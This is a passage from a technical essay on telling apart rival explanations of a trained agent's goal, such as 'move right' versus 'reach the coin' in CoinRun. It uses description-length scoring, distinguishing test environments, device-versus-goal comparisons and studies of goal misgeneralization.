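Two-part scoring includes such an assumption from the start. If the observer uses the same epsilon-greedy planner for all rivals and keeps the error rate below chance, no hypothesis can use a planner that ignores or reverses its goal. The comparison between "move right" and "reach the coin" then has a definite answer. In the worked example, "move right" led by 113 bits.

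The answer still depends on which planner the observer fixed. If the observer had fixed a planner under which the agent believes every coin is at the far right, "reach the coin" would predict running right wherever the coin really was. Both goals would then make the same predictions, and the lead would fall from 113 bits to the one-bit difference in the length of their wording.

The observer could instead give each hypothesis its own planner and count any additions to the planner towards the hypothesis's length. If the false belief takes 15 bits to state, "move right" leads by 16 bits. Further play would not change that, because the two hypotheses predict the same actions everywhere. Attributing this belief to an agent that has just run past a coin in plain view seems absurd because of what we assume about how agents use their eyes. The score reflects that assumption only if the observer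 builds it into the planner.

### The cost of containing the policy

Fixing the planner does not exclude every degenerate pair. A goal that gives −1 for each departure from the policy and 0 otherwise makes the policy optimal, so an epsilon-greedy planner will predict that policy. A small grammar can't express this goal, and in a richer language the goal has to contain the policy, so all of the policy's bits count towards L(H).

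Armstrong and Mindermann require a planner and reward function to reproduce the policy exactly, but a short goal such as "move right" can be wrong about some actions as long as its total description length includes the corrections. Which description is shorter depends on the length of the record.

Suppose the whole policy takes 400,000 bits to describe, the length of the 50,000-byte training code in the earlier chess example, and the network always takes its preferred action, so this description leaves no errors. "Move right" takes 3 bits to describe. Each step has four available actions, and "move right" is wrong on 5 per cent of steps. If the error rate is known, the corrections average 0.366 bits per step.

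| Steps recorded | "Move right" plus corrections | List of the recorded actions | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| 100,000 | 36,600 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 366,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 731,000 | 4,000,000 | 400,000 |

The list of actions never beats the short goal, because it adds 2 bits per step, but the whole policy beats the short goal after about 1.1 million steps. A planner that predicted the agent's mistakes better would delay that point. With errors on only 1 per cent of steps, the short goal would stay ahead for about 4.1 million steps.

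An agent can meet two million levels in training, so an observer who can run the network freely could collect a record long enough for an exact copy of the policy to get the lowest total score. The observer would then have to look for the best *goal* deliberately. The longer record would not narrow the gap between "reach the coin" and "move right", because that gap also grows with each step on which their predictions differ.

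Some imitation goals are much shorter because they refer to a policy without listing it, such as "do what this planner would do if the goal were to move right". If the extra words take 10 bits, this goal scores 142.5 bits in the worked example, against 132.5 for "move right" and 245.3 for "reach the coin". Simplicity therefore favours the sensible wording, "move right", by only 10 bits. The choice hardly matters for prediction, since both wordings predict the same actions, but it would matter to someone who replaced the planner to see what a more skilful agent would do. The new planner could find better routes if its goal were "move right", but would repeat the old ones if given the imitation goal.

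### What the training history adds

We know much more about where a network's policy came from than about where a person's did. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that a policy from reinforcement learning can be written as a training algorithm plus a procedure for assigning rewards.

That combination is itself a planner and a goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the training algorithm takes a reward function and returns a policy. In CoinRun, that function rewards the coin, so the shortest exact description of an agent that runs past coins may contain the goal "reach the coin". Adding the logarithm of the running time would lengthen the description by only about 60 bits, even for 10¹⁸ operations. The description correctly records how the policy was produced, but it contains the rewarded goal rather than the behavioural one, and an observer who searched for the shortest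 exact pair could easily confuse the two.

Knowing the training history helps rule out sign reversal. If training went well, the observer can assume that the agent is fairly good at collecting coins on the training levels. This excludes "avoid the coin, but plan backwards". It doesn't exclude "move right", which does equally well there. The observer also can't treat the training levels as tasks with a known goal, the way Shah and colleagues did with their simulated agents. The observer knows what the training rewarded, but is trying to find out whether the agent adopted that goal.

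The observer can also inspect the network itself. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident play that his hand is even better. Both accounts fit the call, but an observer could tell them apart by reading her program. If she wants money, she calls when her chance of winning, estimated from the cards, is above one half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she calls when that chance, estimated from his behaviour, is below one half. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a trained network have no names, so someone first has to work out what they represent.

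## Test environments in which rival goals predict different actions

An observer who can't interpret a network's variables has to infer the agent's goal from its actions. To tell "reach the coin" from "move right", the observer needs a distinguishing environment, one in which the two goal hypotheses predict different actions.

### Steps where the rivals agree

Let P₁(aₜ) and P₂(aₜ) be the probabilities that two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, give to the action the agent took at step t. If the observer knows the error rate, the difference between their error terms is a sum with one entry per step:

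L(D|H₂) − L(D|H₁) = Σ log₂ (P₁(aₜ) / P₂(aₜ)).

When both hypotheses assign the same probability to the agent's action, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so such steps add nothing to the total, however many there are. This is true even when the shared prediction is wrong. A mistimed jump on a training level, for example, counts equally against both goals and cancels out.

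An unknown error rate complicates this slightly. If the observer estimates one rate from the whole record, many correct predictions on training levels lower the estimate, so each later error takes more bits to encode. This is why the gap in the worked example was 152 bits with one rate and 112 bits with separate rates. Steps where both goals predict the same action can widen or narrow the gap in this way, but they can't reverse it as long as both goals do better than random guessing.

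### The expected evidence from one step

Suppose H₁ is right, meaning that the agent really does choose its actions with the probabilities P₁. In a given situation, each step then adds to H₁'s lead an average of

D(P₁ ‖ P₂) = Σ P₁(a) log₂ (P₁(a) / P₂(a))

bits, where the sum runs over the available actions. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, so the right hypothesis gains on average wherever the rivals disagree.

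Take the simplified game with four actions, a 5 per cent error rate, and a coin to the character's left. If the agent goes right, "move right" gains 5.83 bits on "reach the coin", the difference between the costs of a wrong and a right prediction. If the agent goes left, "move right" loses the same amount, and if the agent jumps or waits, nothing changes. An agent that follows "move right" goes right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 1/60, so the average gain is

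0.95 × 5.83 − (1/60) × 5.83 = 5.44 bits.

The calculation is the same for a coin-seeking agent, with the two goals swapped. The 37-bit gap in length against "reach the coin" in the pixel-level language would therefore disappear, on average, after about seven steps on which the goals predict different actions. Seven steps are enough only about 70 per cent of the time, because the agent has to act as "reach the coin" predicts on every one of them. Ten steps are enough about 98 per cent of the time. The earlier estimate of 13 steps was higher mainly because a code with an unknown error rate uses fewer bits per error for a goal that is often wrong.

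Some disagreements are milder because one goal favors no action. In a level without a coin, the simple planner for "reach the coin" assigns each action a probability of one quarter. If the agent then runs right, as "move right" predicts, each step adds only 1.63 bits to that goal's lead.

### Choosing a test

An observer can rate a test before running it by blending the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its current probability, and then calculating the average divergence of the separate predictions from the blend. The result is the expected information about which hypothesis is right. For two equally probable goals it can't exceed one bit, since one bit settles a choice between two. A step with the coin on the left is expected to provide 0.85 bits, a step with no coin 0.42 bits, and a step on a training level none.

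The best test depends on which rivals remain. Suppose "reach the coin", "move right" and "move to the wall" are equally probable. Putting the coin on the left in the middle of a level separates only "reach the coin" from the other two, for an expected 0.77 bits of information. A better test puts the character at a wall it can walk through, with the coin in view behind the character. Now "reach the coin" predicts going left, "move right" predicts going through the wall, and "move to the wall" predicts staying put, for an expected 1.32 bits.

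In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh start from every possible reward function over a set of states, rather than a short list of rivals, and let the observer test the agent in environments from a fixed collection. At each round, their algorithm picks the environment that would eliminate the most reward functions in the worst case over the agent's possible behaviors. They prove that choosing environments one at a time in this way takes at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best plan of n experiments can guarantee, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume of reward functions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never eliminates more reward functions after other experiments than it would have before them.

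### Ambiguities that new environments can remove

Amin and Singh also separate the ambiguities that experiments can remove from those they can't. Rescaling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the best policy, and they regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. However, such a reward does no better than random guessing in a two-part score.

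The removable kind, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards fit all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever it is on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the agent then goes to y, y has some value, and the observer can begin to work out how much.

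An observer with full control over the environment's rules could remove this ambiguity quickly. Amin and Singh pair up the states and let the agent stay or switch within each pair. Each round eliminates half the states until the best one is left, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and keeps halving the range of odds until the state's value is known precisely enough. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the desired precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1 per cent, about 21 experiments would be enough.

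This requires an optimal agent that adapts immediately to any new rules, and an observer who sees the agent's whole policy each time. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. In their simulations, the observer could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer saw the agent in only one maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, in order to generalise to new tasks rather than imitate behaviour in the old ones.

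### Letting the agent run or placing it in a state

The easiest test is to move the coin and let the agent play. The agent's choices then determine which situations get recorded. If H₁ is right, its expected lead from a run is the expected number of steps spent in each situation times the divergence there, summed over all situations.

A level built to distinguish two goals can still provide little evidence. The character starts at the far left, so both goals mostly predict running right until it has passed the coin. If it touches the coin on the way, the level ends before the goals predict different actions. In the worked example, 40 of the 100 shifted steps distinguished the goals. If each of those provided 5.44 bits, the average recorded step would provide 2.2 bits, and closing a 37-bit gap would take about 17 steps instead of seven.

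Sometimes running the agent for longer is enough to make rival goals predict different actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no reward. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters. After that, "collect shields" and "collect apples safely" predicted different actions. The agent continued to collect more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

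To save time, an observer can place the character just past the coin, where the goals predict different actions from the start. Amin and Singh make a related distinction between observing an agent's trajectories, which show its actions only in the states it visits, and observing its policy, which covers every state. Placing the agent in chosen states reveals its policy one state at a time.

Starting an agent in the middle of a level works better for some networks than for others. The CoinRun network that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so it would respond to a frame in the same way however the character reached that position. Shah and colleagues used a network with memory in their version, and for that network an abrupt start in the middle of a level would itself be an unfamiliar event. The observer may also choose states that the agent would never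 reach on its own, and the agent's actions in those states are weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

### How the mix of tests changes the score

One goal hypothesis's lead over another is a sum over steps, so it depends on how many tests of each kind the observer runs. These numbers affect only the size of the lead if the agent follows one goal everywhere, but they can determine which hypothesis is ahead if the agent's behaviour varies across tests.

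A hypothetical agent turns back for a coin within three squares and otherwise runs right, and it follows this rule without error. The observer records 100 steps on which the goals disagree. If the coin is near on 30 of those steps, "move right" leads by 40 × 5.83 = 233 bits. If the coin is near on 70 of them, "reach the coin" leads by 233 bits, even though the agent is the same.

Both results are correct, because each goal predicts better on its own set of tests. But the observer should fix the mix of tests before seeing any results, choose it to resemble the situations where the predictions will matter, and report which goal leads and by how much for each kind of test. The separate figures would also show that a longer goal, with a clause about nearby coins, is worth scoring.

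### The CoinRun tests

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so they calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would collect it. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin influenced them somewhat, although they generally ran past it.

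In a replication with ten training runs, Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin. Since only the coin's visibility differed between the two conditions, this is good evidence that the agent collected most of the coins by accident. The two studies are consistent with a weak attraction to the coin, but they rule out "reach the coin" as a good summary of the behaviour.

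A test like this also needs a positive control, an agent that does seek the coin, to show that a coin-seeker would behave differently. Armstrong and colleagues trained one. They first used their company's proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards from unrewarded play on 50 levels with moved coins. One reward was for the coin and the other for the right-hand end, and a human could choose between them by comparing two images. The agent trained on the coin reward went back for the coin in the same situation where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. It collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent, so it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

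Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to pursue the coin at test time if just 2 per cent of their training levels distinguished the rival goals by placing the coin randomly. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

The goals "move right" and "move to the wall" would explain running past a coin equally well. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. If an observer counted each crossing as one outcome and assumed a 5 per cent error rate for both goals, encoding the outcomes would take about 484 fewer bits under "move right" than under "move to the wall".

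The agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from various points in CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, but the actor kept going right. Someone who took the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A two-part score of the recorded actions describes only the actor.

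### Mazes, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran similar tests in mazes. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then repeated the training with the cheese anywhere inside a region around that corner. As the region grew, the mouse found cheese in other parts of the maze more often, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

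Another test used two visual cues, because position and appearance are very different kinds of cue. An agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line in the test mazes. It went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. "Reach the yellow thing" therefore describes its goal better than "reach the line", though training gave no reason to prefer either.

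The choice of code also matters a lot when there are only two outcomes. "Reach the line" was wrong on about 91 of 102 trials and "reach the yellow thing" on about 11. A code that averages over every error rate from 0 to 1 gives both the same length, about 54 bits. If the code excludes error rates above one half, which are worse than chance here, "reach the yellow thing" gives a description about 55 bits shorter.

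In the keys-and-chests game, an agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The goals "collect keys" and "open chests" predict different actions mainly once the agent has enough keys for the remaining chests, so a score for the whole episode would mix those steps with many that don't help distinguish the two goals.

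### A calculation on scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues calculated probabilities for whole sets of hypotheses in a 20 by 20 grid. Each candidate goal was to reach a particular accessible square or to reach a marked goal square that could move. They gave every goal the same prior probability and used an epsilon-greedy planner with the error rate averaged out. They compared the goals as a group with a collection of devices, which are rules that map observations directly to actions without a goal.

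The tests used scripted paths, not a trained network. One script always went to the marked square, and another went to the square's old position after the square had moved. The calculated probability of having some goal was above 99.9 per cent for both, but only 6.7 per cent for a third script, which moved at random until it met a memorised route. These results support the distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and losing the ability to pursue one.

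Their formula also gives a probability for each separate goal, but they report results only for goals in general compared with devices in general. With equal priors, the length of a goal's description has no effect. They add that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. None of the CoinRun, maze or keys studies includes a full two-part score for a trained network's goal. The leads in bits given here for the wall and gem tests include only the error term.

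### Distinguishing levels in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training more finely. As in their theorem, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on a non-distinguishing level also pursues the right one perfectly. On a distinguishing level, such an agent's reward under the right goal can fall short of the best possible by more than a set amount.

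An observer can sometimes learn from a level that is non-distinguishing in this sense. Suppose two routes to the coin are equally short and the wrong goal favours one of them. Training never penalises the agent for always taking that route. But the right goal predicts an even split, so each such choice adds about 0.85 bits on average to the wrong goal's lead.

They trained agents on three grid games with distinguishing levels making up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the total, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share was large enough:

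| Game | Rewarded goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents earned little of the intended reward on distinguishing levels, but they scored highly on those levels under the wrong goal and did well on ordinary levels. That combination separates a wrong goal from poor skill. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun lies between the thresholds in the table, so there is no reason to expect one figure to hold for every game.

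Training can also keep choosing the levels on which the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training gives it more and more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this kind of training is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. Every version they tried worked in the cheese-in-the-corner game with only 1 per cent distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which could edit levels and knew the exact best reward for each, worked in all three games at every non-zero share they tested. When the same method had to estimate the best reward from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, where agents rarely happen to get a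 high reward in distinguishing levels.

An observer could use the idea to find test levels without first thinking of a rival goal. But regret is also high on levels that are too hard for the agent, so the observer would still have to score goal hypotheses on the levels the search found.

### When a test breaks the agent's skill

A new environment may leave the agent unable to pursue any goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view, it got stuck, which neither "follow the partner" nor "visit the spheres in order" predicts. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. "Follow the partner" predicts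 this behaviour well.

The observer can use the error terms to help tell a wrong goal from failed skill. If the agent has the wrong goal, one hypothesis should still encode its actions in far fewer bits than random guessing would. If its skill has failed, every goal hypothesis may need about as many bits as guessing, and differences between the hypotheses then mean little. However, a stuck agent that happens to press one button repeatedly can still give one hypothesis a large, misleading advantage.

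Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that repeated failure may reflect an agent's limits instead of its goals. Their language-model agent chose fewer optimal moves as its grid got larger and more cluttered. Tests that demand little skill reduce this problem. In one, the researchers placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths to the target, so that the choice of path depended more on preference than on ability. They compared the results with an identical grid that had no key. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. In another grid with an equally useless key, it did so in only 17 per cent, so a preference measured in one layout may not carry over to another.

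### What the tests leave undetermined

Every test varies some features and holds the rest fixed. Moving the coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from "move right", but if the coin looks the same, it can't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the round yellow thing". Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves very many features unchanged, including some nobody would think to list, such as the absence of a pandemic. Any finite set of tests also leaves such features unchanged.

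In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a training environment as having goal-environment ambiguity between two goals if the goals have exactly the same optimal policies under every set of conditions used in training. Suppose training rewards one of these goals and, under some conditions not used in training, every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly by the rewarded one. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method may produce any agent that is fully capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the other goal under new conditions.

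They apply the result to an AI that learns from a human engineer's judgments to predict whether code is correct. If all the engineer's judgments in training are right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies there. An environment that distinguishes these goals would need code with an error that the engineer misses, and the observer would need another way to know about the error.

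The definition compares only optimal policies, so an ambiguous environment can still provide a little evidence when an agent makes mistakes. If a CoinRun character overshot the coin on a training level and landed between the coin and the wall, the goal "reach the coin" would predict that it turns back. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, this theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely.

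Bellot and colleagues examine how far an agent's observed behaviour constrains its behaviour in new conditions. They prove that if the agent knows some part of its environment has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before. Past behaviour constrains the agent's choice more tightly if the change fixes a variable at a value that was common in training, and watching the agent in several environments tightens the limits further.

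These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. If the agent has some other goal, and the observer doesn't know how it relates to the observed reward, Bellot and colleagues conclude that the observer cannot narrow down the agent's choices under new conditions. Knowing how the two are related helps somewhat. In their medical example, utility runs from 0 to 1, so one treatment's expected advantage over the other lies between −1 and 1. An observer who knows the goal can infer that one particular treatment's advantage is at least −0.4. If the AI instead has its own notion of health, which is satisfied at least 90 per cent of the time when the intended one is, this lower bound falls to −0.64. The observer cannot rule out either treatment with either bound.

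These are worst-case limits that count every internal model consistent with the record, however contrived. A two-part score gives longer hypotheses less weight, so it can favour one prediction where Bellot and colleagues would allow several. If no test has varied a feature, that preference depends only on the lengths of the descriptions, and therefore on the language the observer chose to write them in.

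## Reflexes, graded preferences and changing goals as rival explanations

A two-part score ranks only the hypotheses on the observer's list. If the list contains just "move right" and "reach the coin", one of them will get the best score even if the agent has no goal, has several goals at once, or switches between goals. The list therefore needs some hypotheses other than a single fixed goal.

### A reflex that looks like a goal

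"Move right" is ambiguous. The agent could want to be as far right as possible, or it could have a reflex to press right and jump when something is in the way. The reflex is a device hypothesis, a direct rule from observation to action. The permeable wall doesn't distinguish the two, because either kind of agent would run straight through it.

A detour separates the two hypotheses. Suppose a wall too high to jump blocks the way, and the only route over it is a staircase that starts five squares to the left. An agent that wants to be further right should turn back and climb, while an agent with the reflex should keep pressing against the wall. The hypotheses predict opposite actions on the five leftward steps, which together change the score by 29 bits under the 5 per cent code. Treating the whole level as one outcome gives a more cautious estimate of 4.2 bits.

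A successful detour is good evidence against the reflex hypothesis, but a failure to detour is harder to interpret, because the agent may want to be on the right but never have learned to plan a way round. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can still use the reflex hypothesis for such an agent, since it will get stuck whether it has a reflex or a goal it can't plan for.

The difference also affects how the agent's failure is classified. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal misgeneralization only if goals, taken as a group, predict it better than devices do, so a pure reflex to press right would not qualify. They classify "move right" as a directional proxy, whereas the corner of a maze is a location. Shah and colleagues describe the same CoinRun behaviour as reaching the end of the level, which is also a location. Moving in a direction is closer to a reflex than seeking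 a location is, because an agent can do it without knowing where anything is.

### Scoring devices against goals

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle by hand around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and asked whether a goal or a device explained its path better. There were four possible goals, one for each balloon, and the planner was epsilon-greedy.

A device chose its move from two facts: what was in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and which way it had last moved. That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so writing out one complete rule table would take 48 bits. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all such rules instead. In each context, the probability of a move is

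(times the triangle made that move there before + 1) / (visits to that context + 4).

The first move in a new context takes 2 bits. Six identical moves in one context take 6.4 bits, compared with 12 for guessing, and contexts that never occur take none. A device hypothesis therefore takes few bits when the triangle meets few contexts and always makes the same move in each.

Orseau and colleagues give the codelengths in nats, each about 1.44 bits:

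| Path | Devices | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" explains the second path more simply than a desire to avoid walls. On the direct path to a balloon, a goal is the better explanation by 6.9 nats, or odds of nearly 1,000:1. A goal also explains the roundabout path better, because the triangle got to the balloon even though it was hard to reach.

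Some systems fall near the boundary between reflexes and goal-directed behavior. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, which we can describe as a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") in about the same number of words.

The planner's length cancels when comparing two goals that share it, but a device doesn't use a planner, so comparing a goal with a device depends on whether the observer counts that length. Orseau and colleagues give goals and devices equal prior probability and add no bits for planning. If the observer counted a 2,000-bit planner, devices would give the shorter total description on every path in the table. Leaving out the planner's length seems reasonable if the observer already has a planner and uses it to explain many agents, but the choice should be explicit.

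In a universal language, the distinction between devices and agents is less clear. A device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds little more than the length of an interpreter to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting running time, which penalizes devices that plan. But if the planning time for goals still isn't counted, goals have an unfair advantage, and almost everything may look like an agent. To correct this, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each goal twice.

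### Goals that change along the way

In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. With one fixed goal for the whole path, the codelength was 92.1 nats, worse than the 64.5 nats for devices. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have concluded that the triangle had no goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the codelength fell to 30.3 nats.

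They did this with a switching prior, under which the probability of changing goals after step t is 1/(t + 1). If the goal never changes, the probabilities of keeping it multiply to

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

so allowing for changes that never happen adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits, or 7.7 bits after 200 steps. An actual change at step t takes about log₂(t + 1) bits for its timing, plus the logarithm of the number of goals to say which one comes next. With four goals, a change at step 20 takes 6.4 bits.

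Adding bits for each change of goal stops an observer from explaining every odd move as a change of mind. In the worked example, the agent did what "reach the coin" predicted on 3 of the 40 steps where the goals disagreed. Suppose those steps came in a row, around step 250. Explaining them as a brief switch to the coin adds two changes of goal at about 9 bits each, or about 18 bits, and removes three errors at 5.8 bits each, or 17.4 bits. The total length barely changes, so three steps are not enough to show that the agent's goal changed.

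A detour can also be part of one more complex goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared four accounts of how people interpret such paths. The agent could have one fixed goal, a goal that might change at any step, or a fixed goal with a possible subgoal on the way. The fourth account was a rule of thumb that looks only at the agent's latest move. People watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes, and the researchers measured how closely each account's predictions correlated with their judgments:

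| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Infer an earlier goal afterwards | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal account could explain detours only as noise, so its best-fitting rationality parameter on the first task was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goals account.

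Some of the mazes had a gap in the central wall. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the exit that the gap led to. They inferred much less from the same walk around a solid wall. When the alien later turned towards that exit, they quickly concluded that its goal had changed.

In the third task, people saw up to four complete paths before predicting another. They inferred a subgoal when the detours were large and passed through the same square from different starting points. Baker and colleagues point out that enough subgoals can fit any path, so each one needs to be justified. On their 17 by 8 grid, naming a subgoal takes about 7 bits. The description includes these bits once, however many paths go through the square, but it has to encode a change of goal each time one happens. Repeated detours through one place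 therefore favour a subgoal, whereas a change of goal is the better explanation for a single unexplained turn.

These experiments show which explanations people find natural, but not which are true of the agents, because the aliens had no goals beyond the paths the experimenters drew.

### Short programs for behaviour

A device can be a program instead of a table of contexts. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, look for short Python programs that reproduce an agent's actions, such as "move up until you hit a wall, then move down". Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write candidate programs based on part of the agent's path. It gives each program a prior probability and assumes a small rate of random errors. To predict the next action, it weights the programs by how well they explain the path.

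This is close to a two-part score, except that the prior is the probability the language model gives to the program's text when given the actions the program is meant to explain. A reader decoding a message would not have those actions yet, so the prior doesn't give a valid codelength for the program. Using it also counts some of the evidence twice.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid world, on people acting out the same ten scripts, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated home. They compared it with AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals, and with a language model that predicted actions directly. The percentages are for the best version of each method, and cover the next ten actions in the grid world but only one action in the home:

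| Behaviour | ROTE | AutoToM | Direct prediction | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | 52% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| People | 33% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Household agents | 54% | 5% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as 25 people who tried the same task. Its programs also transferred to new grid layouts better than the other methods, though they lost some accuracy. Higher accuracy correlated with shorter programs, even though ROTE does not explicitly penalise length. That fits the case for short descriptions, but the language model had been prompted to write concise code.

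These results do not show that goals are a poor way to explain behaviour. AutoToM did no better than guessing on two of the three kinds of behaviour, so it represented goal inference poorly. The scripted agents also ran on programs, which favours a method that searches for programs. People predicted better than ROTE on some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE did better on repetitive patterns.

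Some of the scripts search for the shortest path to a block, so a program that reproduces one may contain a planner and a goal. An observer can write both reflexes and goals as code in the same language, and the total length includes a planner whenever the program needs one.

### Preferences that come in degrees

An agent may also have several goals of different strengths. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents were trained in one stage and others in two stages, each with a different goal. In some stages, the maze also held a second object that earned no reward.

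They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The single goal "reach the red cross" doesn't usefully predict whether an agent will choose a black cross or a red diamond, and nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects.

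Mostly they did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

When fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties.

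Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent in the earlier gem test preferred a colour match over a shape match, so shape does not matter more than colour for all trained agents.

Earlier goals also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences when the goals shared a feature, but made no strong difference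 otherwise.

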